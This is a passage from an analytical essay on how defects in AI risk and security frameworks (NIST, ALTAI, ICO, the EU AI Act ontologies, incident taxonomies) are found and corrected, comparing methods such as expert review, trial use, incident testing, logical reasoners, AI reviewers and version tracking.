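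The individual concerns still hold. Anyone can look up "regular tracking" and see that the text gives no frequency for it. I would use the study as a list of phrases to tighten and ignore its percentages.

### Were these ever security standards?

Criticising these three documents for weak security controls may be unfair, because their purpose was not to secure AI systems. NIST's framework covers AI risks in general, ALTAI covers trustworthiness, and the ICO toolkit covers data protection.

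Madhavan and colleagues accept part of this. They don't suggest that the frameworks fail at their original missions, but criticise organisations that rely on them for security. That criticism is fair if such organisations are common, but the study didn't measure how many there are. Stevens and colleagues had a stronger case because the three standards they examined are about security and are mandatory for the organisations they cover, and experts had seen them used as checklists.

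"Perfect compliance" also fits ALTAI poorly, because ALTAI is a voluntary questionnaire that an organisation can complete perfectly while honestly answering "no" to half the questions. The paper's appendix mistakenly describes ALTAI as backed by fines.

It is also not certain which NIST document the researchers read. The paper's abstract names the framework, but its results table names the framework's Playbook, an optional companion with suggested actions. A University of Guelph notice about Madhavan's research also names the Playbook. The difference affects how serious the findings are, because vague wording matters less in an optional suggestion than in a standard's requirements.

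The objection is weakest for the ICO toolkit, because data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and a company can't protect data if it doesn't know where the data goes. The objection is strongest where the concerns have little to do with security. The researchers defined a concern as text that could weaken security measures and so expose data or allow unauthorised access. Yet they count ALTAI's lack of a consistent definition of fairness as a concern, and illustrate it with Amazon's biased recruiting tool. The incidents they cite also can't show that following a framework caused harm. Every incident they give for NIST, including Uber's fatal self-driving crash, happened before NIST published the framework in January 2023.

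Companies may be using general frameworks for security because they lack a better option. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists establishing AI security standards as future work. Such standards would have to identify which components to protect, what threatens them and what counts as adequate protection. A company worried about model theft needs to know all three, and rewording "acceptable limits" in NIST's framework wouldn't tell it any of them.

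### What close reading misses

Both studies checked for false alarms but not for missed problems, since the experts judged only what the researchers had already found. The grid expert volunteered a problem the researchers had missed. Smaller power stations must follow fewer rules, and the rules are public, so an attacker can work out which stations probably lack a particular defence. Someone checking whether each rule is adequate could easily overlook this, because the weakness lies in which stations the rules apply to.

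Someone reading a framework line by line can miss risks that it never mentions. An experienced reader may notice an omission, but checking the framework against an outside list of risks is more reliable.

Reading one line at a time also creates false alarms when another line resolves the apparent problem. Stevens and colleagues dropped 11 possible issues in the tax standard because later sections clarified them. They didn't search other documents for solutions as systematically, and they couldn't see what organisations do on their own initiative. For example, they objected that the tax standard leaves the names of a taxpayer's spouse and children unprotected. Officials in New York City rejected this because the city encrypts whole tax records. But the standard doesn't require this, so another city might not. *Above and Beyond*, by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, studies organisations that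 add their own security measures to fill such gaps.

Two controls can also conflict even if each is sound on its own. Suppose a framework requires a company to keep every chatbot conversation for a year so that it can investigate incidents, and elsewhere requires it to delete personal data after 30 days. Each line is clear and enforceable, so a researcher who rates the lines one by one could pass both. But a company that obeys the deletion rule destroys evidence it needs for investigations.

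A line-by-line reading that assumes perfect compliance misses ordinary failures to follow the standard. The US power company Duke Energy received a $10 million fine for 127 security violations between 2015 and 2018. The regulator partly blamed confusion about who was responsible for what, so better wording might have prevented some of the violations, but an auditor still has to check what people actually do.

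Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that a different team might find different issues. Their logs record who found each issue independently, which could help estimate how many the team missed. With the capture–recapture formula from earlier, if one reader finds 30 issues, another finds 25, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 25 / 20, or about 38. The two readers found 35 between them, so about three are still missing. But readers with similar training tend to overlook the same issues, so the real number is probably higher.

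## Other ways to catch and correct defects

A team that reads a standard line by line works only from the text and its own knowledge. Publishers can also ask outsiders to comment, watch people use a draft, compare the draft with real failures, or check it with software. Researchers have measured few of these practices on AI frameworks, so some of the evidence below comes from related fields.

### Comments, ballots and expert panels

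When a standards body opens a draft for comment, anyone with enough time can object to it. Committee members can also vote to reject it, as they did with the early draft of the European quality management standard. People who will have to follow the standard are good at spotting instructions that are unclear or expensive. They have less reason to point out a missing duty, and the people it would protect, such as job applicants, may never hear about the draft.

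Publication can expose other defects too. Journalists discovered fictitious sources in South Africa's draft AI policy about two weeks after it opened for comment. I know of no study that measures what share of a draft's defects publication exposes. The number of comments is a poor substitute for such a measure, because hundreds of the 1,288 comments on the European draft could be about one clause.

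An expert panel is smaller, and its organisers choose who takes part. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked what the field should work on, and agreeing on terminology was among the priorities. Some of the people who designed the interviews and the workshop work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could profit from the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation that managed the review, therefore gave the peer reviewers a full statement of these interests and asked them whether the method could favour the people who held them. Framework publishers could copy this step with little effort.

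Panels are better at suggesting risks than at scoring them. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers anticipate harms, three of seven raters scored each of 895 possible harms. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. I wouldn't delete a category just because one panel gave it a low score.

### Trial use before publication

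In a trial, people apply a draft framework to real cases, and the publisher records where they hesitate or disagree. The clearest before-and-after result comes from outside AI auditing. *HarmPot* (2024) describes three annotators judging how much offline harm social media posts might cause. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.25 in the first round. The researchers then merged overlapping categories (race, ethnicity and nationality became "descent"), added others and clarified the instructions, and agreement rose to 0.53.

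They made all these changes at once, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the merger. No one has shown that an AI framework would improve as much. Merging also loses detail, because an auditor who records only "descent" can't tell whether a tool disadvantages people by race or by nationality.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a more closely related pilot, which tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents. The researchers removed duplicates through discussion, and two of them coded 16 incidents. Three then applied the improved version to five more incidents, with agreement between 0.65 and 0.78. They disagreed most about harm, a subject two of them had much less background in than the third. Because the testers had helped write the categories, people who hadn't would probably agree less.

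Schnitzer and colleagues avoided that problem by testing their AI Act questionnaire on employees who had systems of their own. While building it, they had found that four risk levels weren't enough, so they added an "out of scope" result and allowed a system to be both high-risk and subject to transparency duties. After watching 11 people use a test version, they turned their observations into statements and asked the participants to confirm or reject them.

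Even a small trial can catch common problems. A question that confuses 20% of users has a 91% chance of confusing at least one of 11 testers (1 − 0.8¹¹), and a 49% chance with three testers. A trial is much less likely to reveal a missing risk, because testers who work through the draft's questions have little reason to think about anything else.

### Testing a taxonomy against real incidents

A publisher can also sort a collection of AI incidents into the taxonomy and count those that fit no category. This works like a completeness check, but uses incidents instead of an outside list.

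*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) merges two published lists of harms and compares them with incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) matches its records of agent failures to a top-ten list from OWASP, the software security organisation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) builds a new taxonomy of failures between people and agents from 695 incidents, then checks it on a few more. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports of what people did after AI failures to test MIT's taxonomy of countermeasures.

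| Study | What it sorted | What didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499 generative AI incidents | One new type of harm |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records about AI agents | 36 records, marked out of scope |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 23 further incidents | None |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses described in 6,893 news texts | 9,629 of 23,994 labels (40%) |

The lists of harms covered the incidents well, and Li and colleagues added only "overburdening ecosystems". Their starting list of causes covered them less well because it dealt with engineering failures, while many incidents came from how people used a system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the same mismatch. One of the database's taxonomies classifies technical failures, but the database also includes harm from systems with no technical fault.

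Kumar and colleagues report that they matched every record within the OWASP list's scope, but they also decided which records were in scope. The list fits 93% of all 487 records. The registry includes physical autonomous systems and the list is about software agents, so I wouldn't call the remaining 7% a defect. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly give no figure for agreement between reviewers.

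The 23 incidents that all fitted the taxonomy are weaker evidence than they may seem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* takes them as a sign of saturation, meaning that new cases no longer require new categories. But even if 12% of incidents required a new category, 23 in a row would still fit about one time in twenty (0.88²³).

The 40% misfit needs the opposite correction. Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a 67% increase in coverage because they divide the new labels by the old ones instead of by the total. Their four new categories include lawsuits and fines, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility. MIT's taxonomy is about reducing risk, so it was sensible to leave out denying responsibility, which doesn't reduce it. Withdrawing a dangerous feature does belong in the taxonomy, but it has no separate entry there, although "Incident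 Response" could include it. A language model extracted the responses, drafted the new categories and assigned the labels, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

### What incident collections leave out

Every incident test depends on which incidents people report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gives the overlap between two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In a subset of incidents with "agent" in the title, one collection had 16, the other had 20, and six were in both. The capture–recapture formula from earlier estimates the total at 16 × 20 / 6, or about 53. The two collections contain 30 between them, so roughly 23 such incidents may be in neither. The true number is probably higher, since famous incidents are likely to reach both.

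Slow harms are harder to find because, as Li and colleagues point out, both collections define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of skills or damage to the climate rarely qualifies. The collections also can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports only two incidents under human rights and civil liberties among its 1,331 cases involving children, but that low count doesn't justify deleting the category.

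Incidents are more useful for showing what a framework underweights. Rao and colleagues compared the MIT repository with 869 incidents. Malicious use and misinformation caused the largest share of them but got relatively little attention from researchers. The subjects researchers emphasised, such as governance and effects on society, accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents.

The sorting method also has to allow for incidents that fit no category. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page describes 1,600 incidents that a language-model system has classified by risk, cause and severity. If such a system must always choose a category, it will label even the incidents that fit none, which hides the gap in the taxonomy. An "other" category avoids this but can grow too large. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind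 today's language models, would now put most incidents in "other".

### What software can prove about a taxonomy

Software can check a taxonomy for contradictions if someone writes it in a machine-readable form. Golpayegani and colleagues did this for the EU AI Act with two ontologies, which are formal models of concepts and the relations between them. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts, such as "AI system", "risk" and "impact", and 61 relations that can connect them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 specific concepts, including 118 purposes for which people use AI.

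One of their examples is Proctify, a fictional system that watches students during online exams. The description is a series of short statements:

- Proctify is an AI system used in education.
- Its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during tests.
- It has a risk of inaccuracy for people with darker skin.
- It has bias testing as a risk control.

A university with hundreds of such descriptions could use SPARQL, a query language, to list every system with a stated risk but no control. Golpayegani and colleagues use SPARQL to produce risk documentation. They use another language, SHACL, to write rules that identify systems on the Act's prohibited and high-risk lists. The high-risk rules rely on a system's domain, purpose, capability, users and the people it affects.

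A program called a reasoner checks the model for contradictions. If the model includes a rule that nothing can be both a person and an AI system, and somebody enters Proctify as both, the reasoner can prove that the entries contradict the rule. It can't do this if nobody has added that rule.

That limit applies to AIRO and VAIR. Golpayegani and colleagues tested both with two reasoners and with OOPS!, a program that scans for common design mistakes. OOPS! flagged some concepts for lacking statements about which other concepts they exclude. The researchers had left these statements out because some things can belong to several concepts at once. This is reasonable, but it means the reasoners can detect fewer contradictions. OOPS! also wrongly reported some concepts as equivalent, so a person has to check its warnings.

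A logical check of a system's description can't prove that the system lacks a risk. If nobody enters the risk for students with darker skin, a search for Proctify's risks won't return it, and the description will still be consistent. To find that risk, somebody has to test the system on real faces or compare the description with an outside list of risks.

Some properties of scoring rules can also be proved. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), an assessor scores security controls from 0 to 3, using evidence such as build logs, and software then rates how feasible various attacks are. The paper proves that every combination of scores produces a rating, that the rating always stays on the scale, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. The last property is worth checking in other frameworks. The old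 credit card standard gave companies more ways to fail if they used automatic monitoring on their wireless networks, which is the sort of mistake this proof rules out.

The proof doesn't cover the assessor's judgement. If she gives a control a 3 when it deserves a 1, the software will do its calculations correctly but use the wrong score. People also decided which controls count against which attacks, and the proof wouldn't catch a mistake in those decisions.

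Wide use doesn't mean a framework has been tested, either. Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed more than 100 works that cite AIRO or VAIR, and only two evaluated any part of either resource. The W3C group's discussion of the concepts, mentioned earlier, was a better check.

### Checking references and using AI reviewers

A reference checker searches for each source in a document's reference list and returns those it can't match. It can catch invented sources and dead links, but a person has to sort the results, because an unmatched entry may be a real source cited with errors, as in KPMG's report. The checker also won't detect that a real source doesn't support the claim, because that requires reading the source.

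Language models may be able to help read frameworks for defects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real astrophysics papers and recorded which ones various AI reviewers found. For two of the best systems, the correlation on citation and numerical errors was about 0.04, so knowing that one had found an error gave almost no clue about whether the other would.

A second reviewer is valuable because it can catch errors the first one misses. If two independent systems find 80% and 91% of the numerical errors, together they will miss only 1.8% (0.20 × 0.09). The better system alone would miss 9%.

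Nobody has shown that these results transfer to AI frameworks. A reviewer can recompute the numbers in an astrophysics paper, but a phrase such as "acceptable limits" has no correct value to check against. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. I know of no test from 2025 or 2026 in which language models reviewed an AI standard with known defects. A researcher could run one at little expense by swapping some of the risk tags in NIST's Generative AI Profile, asking several models to find the changes, and counting both successes and false alarms.

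### Two assessors, one system

A reviewer with criteria separate from the template's can find what the template omitted by reading completed assessments, as GAO did with the 17 infrastructure assessments. But the reviewer can't tell from the finished report alone whether its facts are right. Somebody has to examine the same system or organisation again to check them.

In a rare case described earlier, New York state auditors rechecked companies that city officials had reviewed under the hiring law and found many more problems. Both groups checked whether companies followed the law, not whether the hiring tools were fair.

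MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two experts rated 10 incidents using the same reports and instructions. Their agreement, measured by a kappa weighted to count small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the system's risk level under the EU AI Act. This is the closest evidence I know of on whether two experts assign the same risk level under the final Act, but 10 cases are too few to settle the question.

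The MIT group also compared eight language models' labels with those the experts agreed on after discussion. On the AI Act's levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the group clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the two experts on all five classifications tested. But the group had developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents it used for the test, so the model may do worse on new ones. The group plans to keep some incidents separate next time.

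Opus 4.6 also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time. This consistency is useful for tracking trends, but the repeated answers can still be wrong.

Few audits are repeated, partly because there are few complete ones. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of whole AI systems rather than their separate parts. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be. Auditing everything twice would be expensive, but a client could ask a second assessor to repeat a random tenth of the checks without seeing the first results.

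### Correcting a published framework

After publication, users need to know what changed and which version an old audit used. Eticas handles version tracking well, as it did with the renamed leakage category described earlier. That category had three mechanisms in the version the audit used, and its broader successor has four. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that Eticas keeps its retired entries, including 25 subcategories, and redirects their old identifiers to current ones.

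A redirect prevents a broken link, but it can mislead readers. Someone who follows it from the old audit arrives at a definition that includes confidential business information, which that audit never tested. Eticas wants to reuse old findings in new reports years later, so each finding has to keep its version number. The old definition also has to remain available.

The larger publishers mark changes in different ways:

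- **NIST** numbers the versions of its risk management framework, and the 2023 text provides for a table of changes. I know of no published correction to the wrong tags in the separate Generative AI Profile.
- **ISO** can issue a corrected version, an amendment or a new edition. The year in a standard's name identifies the edition, but a company with an old copy still has to notice the new one.
- **MIT** releases numbered versions of its repository with notes on what it added. Its website and journal paper nevertheless swap the numbers of two risks, which permanent identifiers would help to prevent.

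Golpayegani and colleagues recorded every change to AIRO and VAIR in the projects' GitHub history but didn't release separate versions while the Act was still a draft. A lawyer probably won't reconstruct the changes from that history, though a programmer could. VAIR also still includes some purposes that legislators removed from the Act's high-risk list. This is fine for a general vocabulary, but anyone who used VAIR as a copy of that list would classify some systems wrongly.

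Sidhu and colleagues warn that constant revision makes incident data hard to compare over time. If a publisher splits "misuse" into fraud and cyberattacks, for example, misuse seems to vanish in the year of the change. Classifying one year's incidents under both versions would show how much of a trend comes from the new categories. Kumar and colleagues make this easier by giving each incident a permanent number that doesn't depend on its labels.

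### Who notifies the users of a checklist?

As far as I know, nobody systematically sends corrections to the people who use material copied from a framework. A publisher can announce a correction on its website or email its subscribers. But if a consultant copied 40 questions from a framework into a checklist in 2024 and sold it to 20 companies, the publisher doesn't know that the checklist exists, and the companies may not know which framework the questions came from.

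One way to fix this is to give each concept taken from another document a machine-readable link to its source, as AIRO does. When ISO replaced its 2009 risk vocabulary with ISO 31073:2022, AIRO's researchers updated those links and found that the ontology's design didn't need to change. A checklist could do the same with three extra columns, for the source item, the edition and the date of the last check. The consultant could then search for every question that came from a corrected passage and write to the 20 companies. Contracts could require sellers to do this, since usually only the seller knows both a checklist's sources and its buyers.

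The table matches the main defects to the practices most likely to catch them. "Strong" means a proof or repeated direct tests, "moderate" means at least one relevant measurement or well-documented case, and "weak" means mainly argument or evidence from another field.

| Defect | Most useful practices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or overlapping categories | Trial use, comparing entries by meaning | Moderate |
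| Missing category for a harm that has happened | Completeness check, incident test | Moderate |
| Missing category for a slow or future harm | Completeness check, expert panel | Weak |
| Vague or conflicting term | Line-by-line reading, trial use | Moderate |
| Contradiction in a machine-readable model | Reasoner | Strong, for the rules someone has stated |
| Invented reference | Automated check, then a person | Moderate |
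| Real reference that doesn't support the claim | Reading the source, perhaps with an AI reviewer | Moderate for people, weak for AI |
| Step missing from a template | Independent review with separate criteria | Moderate |
| Wrong finding about a system | Second assessor on the same system | Moderate |
| Outdated item in a checklist | Recorded source and edition, notice from the seller | Weak |
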